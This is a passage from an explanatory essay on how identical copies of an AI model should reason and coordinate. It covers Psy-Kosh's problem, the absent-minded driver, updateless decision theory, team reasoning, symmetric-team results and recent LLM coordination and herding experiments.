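3. So if I say yea, the charity gets 1,000 on tails and 100 on heads, and if I say nay, it gets 700 either way.
4. I should give the answer with the higher expected donation on what I now believe.

The expected value of yea is then 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910, which is more than 700. But if everyone accepts this argument, the charity gets 550 on average.

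The first step, the update, is hard to fault, because if every decider placed a private bet on tails, 90 per cent of the bets would win in the long run. Psy-Kosh also defended it, but held in the same discussion that the payout rules could still make it right for deciders to act as if they had not updated.

The second step is more suspect, because a decider controls only one answer. If the others are going to say nay, saying yea is worth 10 and saying nay is worth 700. If the others are going to say yea, saying yea is worth 910 and saying nay is worth 70. "All yea" and "all nay" are therefore both person-by-person optimal, and the evidence about the coin doesn't settle which to choose. A decider who thinks the others will answer independently should say yea only if each of them is more than about 71 per cent likely to say yea.

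### Counting one choice nine times

One of the replies to the restated puzzle keeps the 90 per cent and gives each decider credit for only a share of the donation. On tails nine people make the choice together, so each takes credit for a ninth of the result:

- yea: 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110;
- nay: 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140.

Nay wins again, and by the same ratio as before the toss. This is no accident. Suppose state i has probability p_i, contains n_i deciders and leads to a donation v_i. A decider's updated probability for that state is p_i n_i / N, where N = Σ p_j n_j is the average number of deciders, here 5. Multiplying by the share v_i / n_i cancels n_i and leaves

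Σ p_i v_i / N,

which is the value beforehand divided by 5. For a choice that all the deciders make together, updating and then sharing the credit always ranks the options as the original plan did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the same repair for Yudkowsky's version, and Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". A small change to the rules makes the repair look less like a trick for getting the right answer. If the coin lands tails, the organiser now picks one of the nine deciders at random and uses only that person's answer. Each decider's answer then has a one-in-nine chance of counting on tails and is certain to count on heads. The expected donation through a decider's own answer is 110 for yea and 140 for nay, with no appeal to shared responsibility.

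If each decider's answer instead triggered a separate donation, there would be no reason to divide a donation's value among the deciders. Yea would be worth 910 per decider and nay 700. The group would also have chosen yea beforehand, since its expected total would be 4,550, compared with 3,500 for nay. The same belief about the coin therefore supports yea when nine people each make a separate choice, but nay when they make a single choice together.

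The original argument therefore probably goes wrong by mixing two sound calculations. Its figure of 910 combines one person's probability with the whole group's choice. If a decider is calculating what its own answer changes while the others' answers stay fixed, it should use the 90 per cent and the full donation. If it is calculating what happens when every decider follows the same rule, it should use either the coin's even odds or the 90 per cent with the credit shared.

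Commenters on the restated puzzle also compared the deciders with an outsider who inspects one of the ten people at random and then answers for the whole group. If that person is a decider, the outsider should say yea, which has an expected value of 910. If not, the outsider should say nay. This policy averages 805. The evidence is worth using here because the outsider could have found a non-decider and would then have answered differently. In Psy-Kosh's problem, non-deciders have no say, and everyone who answers has received the same message whichever way the coin fell.

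Suppose only the copies that see a warning get to act, and any of them can cancel a program's release. If at least one copy is bound to see a warning whether or not the program is faulty, every release will be cancelled. Each copy may still be right that its warning makes a fault more likely.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists argued about a closely related puzzle in the 1990s. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver whose way home is the second exit from a highway. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

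In Isbell's older reading of such problems, the decision maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act at different times. On that reading, two copies with identical information decide at the two exits, and the second acts only if the first drives on.

If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, he earns 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p² on average. The best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he comes to an exit he should think it is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders p for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff appears to be

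(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching seems to raise his payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who always switches will in fact continue with probability 1/3 at both exits and earn 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he started with. The only policy that he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and it earns about 1.19.

This is the same error as in the 910 argument. The driver uses the probability of being at this exit now, but he treats his choice as deciding what he does at both exits, so the formula double-counts any journey that passes both. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 blog post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, made this diagnosis.

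Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is any paradox. They assume that the driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, and that he would reason the same way at the other exit. So he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at the planned 2/3 and ask whether to deviate at this one. Leaving is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, since he can expect 2 by driving on from the first exit. The two values are equal, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

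This test can confirm a good plan but may not find one. Dai objects that several policies can pass it even though only one is best. If the driver can't randomise, no policy passes. His best plan is then to always continue, which has a payoff of 1, but at an exit he would think leaving was worth 2.

Piccione and Rubinstein were not satisfied either. In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should believe that changing his mind once is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They think he should obviously follow his original plan, but they take no firm view on what is wrong with the reasoning at the exit. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) still saw "deeper conceptual unclarities" in problems of this kind.

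*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, gives a case where updating is right. A passenger rides in a car that has an even chance of continuing at each of two exits. For $30 he can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of passing both is one in four, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit he should put the chance at one in three, although he always knew he would reach an exit, and a ticket is then a good buy. Buying one at every exit he reaches earns $5 a journey on average. Each ticket pays out separately, so here he is right to count a journey with two exits twice.

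Piccione and Rubinstein show what can go wrong if someone instead adjusts their beliefs so that each journey counts once, however many decisions it contains. In their example, such a person accepts a bet that appears to offer equal chances of gaining $1.10 and losing $1. The offer comes twice on the losing path, so the real gamble is between gaining $1.10 and losing $2. Copies, too, seem better off keeping their beliefs and correcting how they assign credit for the payoff.

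### Updateless decision theory

Dai's own answer was to have an agent choose a policy without updating first. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he describes an AI that knows its own program and has received some input. It considers every way the world might be, finds all the places where its program receives that input, and picks the output that leads to the best results overall. This became known as updateless decision theory.

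The first version chose an output for one input at a time. *UDT1.01* (2024) compares it to a player that considers only its own move, as if that move were independent of what everyone else decides. That leaves it open to the person-by-person trap. Dai's revised version chooses a complete rule for all possible inputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

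EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where f is a rule from inputs to outputs, E is a way that events could turn out, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the best rule f* before looking at its input X, and then returns f*(X). For Psy-Kosh's deciders that means nay, and for the driver it means continuing with probability 2/3.

An updateless agent can still make full use of evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Its best rule is to base each prediction on the balls left in the urn, as an updating agent would.

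The theory is more demanding in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, knowing it will get nothing back. Sharing the credit can't produce this result, because once the coin has landed heads, only one agent is deciding and only one outcome is left.

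A copy can therefore accept the lesson of Psy-Kosh's problem without becoming fully updateless. The imaginary coordinator of team theory still updates on all the information the copies share. If the copies read in their shared prompt that the coin had landed heads, the coordinator would accept that and keep the $100. An updateless agent would instead choose using the beliefs it held before reading the prompt, which makes it more dependent on those early beliefs, including any mistakes about what was possible.

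### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* reaches similar policies by a different route. An agent first works out which other decisions are linked to its own, then acts as if it controlled all of them. It uses the probabilities of the possible worlds without adjusting them for which observer it happens to be. Armstrong's more modest claim is that agents who follow the theory make certain gains, not that it is the ideal account of rationality.

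Armstrong applies this to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first awakening before the second. Each time she wakes, they offer her a ticket that pays £1 on tails. She should pay up to 67p a ticket if she adds up the gains from both awakenings, but at most 50p if she averages them. Philosophers have long disputed whether her probability for tails should be two thirds or one half, but here her values alone can explain either price.

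This makes it risky to infer an agent's beliefs from its bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that doing badly in such bets does not show that an agent's update was wrong. (EDT is evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about everything correlated with it, including what similar agents will do.) Psy-Kosh's problem supports this point, because a decider can be right to give tails a 90 per cent probability and still be right to say nay.

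### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about. One decider's yea doesn't cause anyone else's, so a causal decider wouldn't count the whole group's result as an effect of its own answer. If it expected the others to keep to an agreement on nay, it would say nay as well. But it would also say yea if it expected everyone else to, even though it knew the group had settled on the worse policy.

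Defenders of the causal view deny that this is a defect in the theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a successor to the updateless approach that also judges a choice by how well the agents who make it fare. One disputed case is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. People who take only the second box mostly get $1 million. But anyone standing in front of the boxes can see what is in them and gets $1,000 more by taking both. On the causal view, leaving the $1,000 is therefore irrational, even though it can be useful to be the kind of agent who would leave it.

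The objection has less force when someone else is choosing the policy. A developer who writes one instruction for ten copies makes a single decision that causes what all ten do. A causal decision theorist in the developer's place would tell Psy-Kosh's deciders to say nay. The dispute still matters for a copy that has no instruction covering its case, or that is deciding whether to follow the one it has.

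### Team reasoning and Hi-Lo

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold studied the problem through ordinary human cooperation. Their favourite example is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low" without talking. Each gets 200 if both choose high and 100 if both choose low. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

High is obviously the right choice, but standard game theory doesn't easily explain why. It recommends the best response to what the other player will do. Here the best response is to match the other player's choice, so the advice depends on what each player expects, and each player's expectation depends on the other's. Both choosing low is another joint policy that neither player can improve alone.

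In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" The player works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, this means choosing high. In Psy-Kosh's problem, it means choosing nay, because the player looks for the rule the ten should follow. The player doesn't need to ask how likely tails is, given that they are a decider.

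One objection is that Hi-Lo doesn't need a new kind of reasoning. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so thinks high and low equally likely, does better by choosing high, because high is the better bet whenever the other is more than one third likely to choose it. This explains the choice without any "we", but it assumes that the other player chooses at random, which neither has any reason to expect. It also wouldn't help at the two doors, where the difficulty comes from the different hints.

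Another difficulty is when to start reasoning as a team. Bacharach treated this largely as a matter of psychology. In his account, people reason as a team when they see a problem as "ours", and features of the situation such as common interests make that more likely. Sugden put more weight on assurance: each member needs reason to believe that the others will do their part. When copies of one model have the same goal, their shared training gives each of them some of this assurance.

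### Copies that are only similar

All these arguments are easiest to apply to perfect duplicates, and copies of a language model are not perfect duplicates. Dai's theory allows for programs that match only on some inputs, but the agent must judge how far its choice determines theirs using an unspecified "mathematical intuition", which Dai lists as an open problem. Armstrong proposes links between decisions that become true if all the agents believe in them. If all the copies expect to answer alike, and therefore choose the best common answer, they will answer alike. But if a copy's context has led it to doubt the link, that copy will break it.

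Bacharach's theory also covers teams in which each member reasons as a team member only with some probability. Members who do reason this way should choose the plan that works best given that others may not. That plan may differ from the one they would choose if everyone took part.

This original calculation uses Psy-Kosh's numbers to illustrate how much similarity a copy needs for nay to be the better choice. Suppose a copy thinks, before the coin toss, that with probability c the other nine will adopt whatever rule it adopts, and that otherwise they will all fall for the 910 argument and say yea. If it adopts yea, the donation averages 550 in both cases. If it adopts nay, the average is 700 when the others follow and only 130 when they don't, mostly because of disagreements. Nay is better when 700c + 130(1 − c) exceeds 550, which requires c to be above about 74 per cent. If the others would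 say nay by default, the copy should say nay however little their reasoning has in common with its own.

Even occasional mistakes in following a policy can greatly reduce the donation. If all ten adopt nay but each decider independently says yea 5 per cent of the time, the average donation falls from 700 to about 556, because at least one of nine deciders will often make a mistake. Nay is still the better rule, since yea with the same error rate averages about 380.

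## When copies must match and when they must differ

The copies at the two doors do badly when they act differently, but on many other jobs copies do badly when they act alike. If four copies have four bugs to fix and all start on the first one in the list, three of them waste their time. Having the same weights makes it easier for copies to match and harder for them to divide up the work.

### Why identical copies collide

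Suppose n copies with identical input face n equally important tasks and cannot communicate. If they follow a deterministic rule, they all choose the same task. If each independently picks a task at random, with equal chances, there are nⁿ equally likely outcomes, and n! of them cover every task.

| Copies and tasks | Share of tasks covered, deterministic rule | Average share covered, random choice | Chance that random choice covers every task |
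|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 0.04% |

No shared rule of this kind has a better chance of covering everything. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N copies draw independently from one probability distribution over K tasks, they all pick different tasks with probability at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K),

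which is n!/nⁿ when N and K both equal n. Two copies with eight tasks avoid a clash at most 7/8 of the time. Their chance of finishing all eight in four steps is at most 27 per cent (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2). The chance that they all pick the same task, by contrast, can be as high as 1. These limits hold for any model, prompt or sampling temperature (the setting that makes a model's output more or less random), so a more capable model can't escape them while its copies have identical inputs.

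*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but it leads to deadlock when both cars do it.

The simplest remedy is to number the copies and give them all the rule "copy i takes task i", so that they cover every task every time. The joint policy is still symmetric because every copy follows the same rule, but the rule assigns a different task to each number. The rule is common information, while each copy's number is local. The number reveals nothing about the bugs, so a lone agent would have no use for it. In a team, though, a copy that ignored its number to stay predictable would ruin the plan, because its assigned task could go undone.

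Copies that use the same random seed draw the same result and go to the same task, so they still need different numbers to split up. A shared seed is useful when copies must match. If the copies also have numbers, they can use the seed to shuffle the task list and have copy i take the i-th item, so that no copy always gets the worst job. Dealing each copy a different card from a shuffled deck is another way of giving it a number.

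*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) shows that randomness unrelated to the state of the world, whether private or shared, cannot improve the results of a static team that chooses its rules jointly. The team's expected result is an average over the possible random draws, so it would do at least as well by always acting as if the best draw had come up. This assumes that members may follow different rules. Copies that must all follow the same rule and have no numbers to tell them apart do benefit from private randomness. Without it, two copies choosing between two tasks always pick the same one, but if each flips its own coin, they cover both tasks half the time.

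If copies can try again, random choices may lead them to act differently. Once two copies happen to pick different tasks, each can keep the one it has. *LoopBench* (2025) uses this idea with rings of 3, 5 or 11 language model agents, each choosing one of two colours and trying to differ from its neighbours. The agents see their own and their neighbours' past choices and keep private notes, so they can notice when they are all switching back and forth together. The comparison leaves out deterministic greedy rules because they provably fail on such rings.

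### What one rule for everyone can achieve

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, work out how good and how stable symmetric policies are. In their example, two identical taxis can each serve a group going home or a group going to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best symmetric policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which averages 1.5.

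Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because if one tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds generally for teams with a shared payoff. If no small change by all the copies together would improve a symmetric policy, then the policy is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no change of any size by a single copy would improve it.

The proof begins by supposing that one copy could gain by switching to some action. If every copy instead shifted a tiny probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one copy switched would be roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more did would be roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from a single switch would outweigh any harm from several at once. This small change would therefore improve the shared policy, which contradicts the assumption that no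 small change could.

If a developer has tuned one rule for all copies until no small change improves it, giving only one copy a different rule can't improve the team's results. Improving them requires changing the rule for at least two copies, as when one taxi always goes home and the other always goes to work.

The converse is false. If each group is so large that it needs both taxis, the team gets 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is still person-by-person optimal, but its average score of 0.5 is the lowest of any symmetric policy.

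The coin-tossing policy is also unstable when the taxis should split up. If one taxi starts going home 60 per cent of the time, the other does best to go to work every time, which raises the average to 1.6. Emmons and colleagues show that, except in certain degenerate games where players are indifferent between actions, a locally optimal symmetric policy withstands small, uneven changes by several copies if and only if it is deterministic. Between 36 and 60 per cent of the best symmetric policies they found were unstable in games with randomly drawn payoffs and two to five players, but none were unstable in games where the highest payoffs required everyone to choose the same action.

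This instability can help the taxis, since the drift leads them to specialise. But it is dangerous if both copies correct at once. For example, two taxis that each notice too many trips home might both switch to trips to work.

Copies that haven't been numbered should sometimes all take the same action rather than try to split up. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that get a payoff of 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Even if each robot chose b with the ideal probability of 10 per cent, exactly one would choose it only 39 per cent of the time, so they should all choose a unless someone numbers them.

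### Labels and focal points

When copies need to match, they need a way to single out one option. In Hi-Lo the payoffs do this, but often the options are equally good. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people then rely on focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Many choose 1, 50 or 100.

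Focal points depend on labels, which strangers may not share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies what agents should do in that case. Two players each choose one of ten levers. They get a reward of 1 for matching on any of nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth. Without shared labels, the nine are interchangeable, so two players who both pick from the nine match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Both should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

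An agent that trains by playing with itself never learns this. It settles on one of the nine levers and always gets 1, but a separately trained agent may settle on another. Other-Play prevents this by randomly relabelling the partner's world in each training game, in ways that leave the rules unchanged. It chooses the policy π that maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where J is the team's score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling.

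Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so a convention such as "a red hint means play your first card" is arbitrary. Agents trained in the usual way scored 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32 and barely changed the score with training partners.

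Because copies of one model have all had the same training, they can use an arbitrary convention that would fail with strangers, provided they all arrive at the same one. Avoiding such conventions would be needlessly cautious, like choosing the 0.9 lever when everyone already prefers lever one.

Two instances of a model give the same answer more often than two people do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares these rates under three instructions.

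| Instruction | Models agree | People agree |
|---|---|---|
| Just pick an answer | 58% | 14% |
| Try to match | 72% | 31% |
| Try to differ | 27% | 4% |

The models do better than people when they should match, but worse when they should differ. Telling the models to differ lowers their agreement from 58 to 27 per cent, but people given that task choose the same answer far less often.

Some of this agreement depends on cues that can easily change. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models matching questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones, where the answers that stood out to people often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in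 a randomly ordered list. Copies can coordinate this way if they see the same list, but not if their search results arrive in different orders.

Copies can also believe they share a convention when they don't. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. She can also end the game to earn 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess to earn 0.5. If both know what the light means, they earn 10. Otherwise, removing the wall is best because it guarantees them 5 points overall.

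When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical instance, play got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob could therefore learn nothing from the light, and guessing was worth 0 on average. The model apparently relied on a shared understanding without working out what each signal would have to mean.

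Gemini 3 Pro consistently followed the convention that the light meant a cat, so it coordinated with itself but failed with models that read the light the other way. Hayler and colleagues proposed instructing models to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and with that instruction the models reliably removed the wall. The rule is sensible for unfamiliar partners, but it would make two copies of Gemini get 5 instead of 10.

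Newer models do much better when they can prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave separate runs of a model up to two hours to write a program for playing a cooperative game. Each run could test its program only against a copy of itself, but was told to make it work well with independently written partners. The runs also got differently worded prompts.

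In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 when paired with themselves and 218 when paired with programs from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play scored 175 and −11 in the same pairings. In the card game Yokai, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with themselves and 7.3 with programs from other runs, while Other-Play agents scored 6.6 and 4.8. Programs written by weaker models scored lower.

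This qualifies Hayler and colleagues' pessimism, much of which concerned older models. But the programs had advantages that a copy making a single choice lacks. The models could revise them over many trials, and in Overcooked V2 they wrote a separate policy for each role, so the players never had to decide who would take which role. The results also depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for a high score in self-play, the more capable models wrote more specialised programs, and scores dropped further when programs from different runs played together.

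### Copies playing one-shot games

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how models act when all they know about the other players is that they run the same model. They ran 13 models through about 53,000 one-round games with no communication. They rotated the names of the actions so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If a is the players' combined payoff, N the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible payoff and W the worst, then the score is

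(a − N)/(O − N) when a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) when it is less.

The best outcome therefore scores +1, the equilibrium 0 and the worst outcome −1. In a two-action game that rewards the players only if they choose different actions, they score 0 if each chooses by coin toss and −1 if they always choose the same action as each other.

Two commercial models did well in the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to it in four, but scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 in the other three. The 11 open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, varied widely. Gemma 3 12B did well in several games that reward matching or mutual cooperation, but in the games that required players to differ, it and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins.

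Sinishaw and colleagues attribute such failures to both instances reasoning the same way, with no player number to break the tie. Yet they queried the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2. If the instances saw those numbers, the commercial models may have used them to choose different actions while the weaker models failed to. That would explain a high score better than reasoning alone, since copies with identical inputs can't reliably act differently.

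The researchers told each player to maximise its own reward, so some of the games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, tested willingness to cooperate as well as ability to coordinate. The matching and splitting games are more relevant to teams.

In games between two teams of two or three agents each, the open models did poorly. With two actions to choose from, the best score in the coordination game was 0.13, and most models scored below the equilibrium. With three actions, nearly every score in every type of game was negative. The commercial models were too expensive to run in these games, so the results provide little evidence of how well teams of the strongest models would do.

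### A role needs a rule

Yuan and colleagues tested splitting and matching in the same environment. Two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to collect eight targets. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if both did. The agents could not send messages, and their prompts differed only in the line that called one the Leader and the other the Follower.

| How the agents reason | Success when they must split | Success when they must match | Success with both types of target |
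|---|---|---|---|
| From the shared scene | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| By predicting the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| By avoiding arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| By deriving a division of labour from the scene and their roles | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

The labels did little by themselves. With sampling randomness turned off, agents that had to choose different targets never finished, whether or not they had labels. A label such as "leader" doesn't specify which targets the leader should take, so both agents chose the same one, clashed, and revised their choice in the same way.

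Predicting each other's choices helped the agents split but made matching less reliable. Their predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they had to match, a task that hardly required predictions, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to split. Hayler and colleagues' rule against arbitrary conventions, in the third row, helped these copies split but cut their success at matching by 30 points.

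In the successful method, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, puts the targets in an order the other agent can also derive, and takes the share assigned to its role. The instructions describe this reasoning, so they supply much of the rule as well as a way of thinking. The high scores come from one model and simple scenes, but they fit the theory closely, because the role is local information that becomes useful once every copy applies the same rule to it.

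### Agreeing on who should yield

Copies can also turn a splitting problem into a matching one. They can all answer "which of us should take this task?" instead of each deciding whether to take it. If their answers match, only the copy they name will take the task.

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tried this with simulated robots on a grid. Two to six robots each had to reach a different goal, and the team's time was the slowest robot's time. Each robot's copy of the model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. When several robots picked the same goal, each copy named the robot that should have it. If the copies disagreed, they waited a step and tried once more. After a second disagreement, the software chose at random.

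Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 from G and 8 from H. A fixed rule that favours the lowest-numbered robot sends robot 1 to G and robot 2 to H, so the team finishes in 8 steps. If both copies instead assign robot 2 to G and robot 1 to H, the team finishes in 5.

The seven open models faced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. The table shows results for four of the models. In the comparison runs, the robots used the same initial rankings but settled conflicts by lowest number. The best possible assignment of goals would have averaged 13.17 steps.

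| Model | Agreement at the first attempt | Average steps, lowest number wins | Average steps, copies name a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Five of the seven models agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B agreed only somewhat more often than the half expected if two copies named robots at random. All seven finished sooner on average than under the fixed rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. These averages probably understate the gain, because they leave out trials that hit the limit of 100 steps, and the number of those trials fell from 37 to 9. Not every trial improved, and Llama 3.2 3B reached the best possible time less often than under the fixed rule.

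The fixed rule is also a weak baseline, because it guarantees agreement but ignores distance. Every copy had the distances, so a short program with a fixed way of breaking ties could have picked the best winner for each conflict, and the copies would never have disagreed. The models' advantage is that nobody had to write that program, which would matter more on jobs where the options are harder to compare in numbers.

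In each conflict, the copies received the same description, costs and payoffs, and differed only in which robot was answering. The study therefore measures how well copies agree when they share nearly all their information. It doesn't measure how much copies lose by discarding evidence, because no copy had any to discard. Measuring that would require one robot to know something the others didn't, such as that a corridor on the way to its second-choice goal was blocked.

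## What is lost when copies suppress what they see

When copies have seen different things, ignoring what they saw can be very wasteful. The waste is easiest to measure when copies act in turn and each one sees what the others chose but not why.

### How a cascade starts

Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people who each reason correctly can still ignore almost all of their combined evidence. This happens in an information cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines as a situation where an agent's best action no longer depends on its private information.

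Suppose many copies of an agent choose in turn between two software libraries, one of which is better. Before any testing, each library is equally likely to be the better one. Each copy runs one test, which points to the better library 70 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier copies' choices but not their test results. It then picks the library that the combined evidence favours, or tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

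The first copy follows its test. If the second copy's test agrees with that choice, the second copy makes the same choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two copies both chose library A. That is about three times as likely if A is better as if B is (0.595 against 0.195). A test result in favour of B is only about 2.3 times as likely if B is better as if A is (0.7 against 0.3), so the third copy should choose A whatever its own test shows. The fourth copy can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third copy's choice. It and every later copy therefore face the same calculation as the third.

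| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | Every later copy is right |
| Both wrong | 19.5% | Every later copy is wrong |
| One of each | 21% | The third copy starts afresh |

In the last row, the two tests must have disagreed, so they cancel out and the line starts afresh. Including these lines, 24.7 per cent settle permanently on the wrong library (0.195 divided by 0.79). A majority vote of 101 test results would pick the wrong library only about once in 75,000 tries.

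Only the first few choices in such a line contain any information, so a thousand identical choices justify only about 75 per cent confidence. The cascade is therefore fragile, and a copy that ran two independent tests, both favouring B, should choose B even after a thousand copies had chosen A.

Each copy in the line makes the best choice for itself, but when it follows the others, later copies can't learn from its evidence. In a line of 100, about 25 copies choose wrongly on average. If the first 15 instead follow their own tests whatever the others do, and the remaining 85 follow the majority of those 15, the average falls to about nine. A team that wants as many right choices as possible should therefore have its early members rely on their own evidence more than a lone agent would. The advice was the opposite in the example of the two doors, where a mismatch was so harmful that both copies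 did best to wait.

### Herding among language models

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language model agents herd after finitely many steps if they learn from one another's actions in the Bayesian way the paper assumes. From then on they all act alike, whatever they privately observe. Experiments are needed to show whether real models reason this way.

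*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known study of music downloads. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs they also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The agents in each population all used the same model but had different personas. The experiment covered 13 models and about 168,000 agents.

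Showing the counts changed every population's recommendations. For all 13 models, when the list put the most recommended songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. In the original study, people's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 runs, but the models' choices did not consistently do so.

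The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to and downloaded music, while the models read lyrics. There was also no right answer, so the experiment shows that early choices have lasting effects but not how often they lead to mistakes. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered by popularity.

Agents can also lose evidence by never collecting it. Each agent read the lyrics of only four songs, and the counts influenced which four, so popularity affected what evidence the agents collected as well as how they judged it. Similarly, if three copies report that a fault is in the database, a fourth may never open the network logs and so never see the evidence in them.

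### What many copies are worth

Copies of one model have a further problem, which is that their mistakes tend to coincide. Suppose n copies each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation c. The average of their estimates then has error variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n copies are worth:

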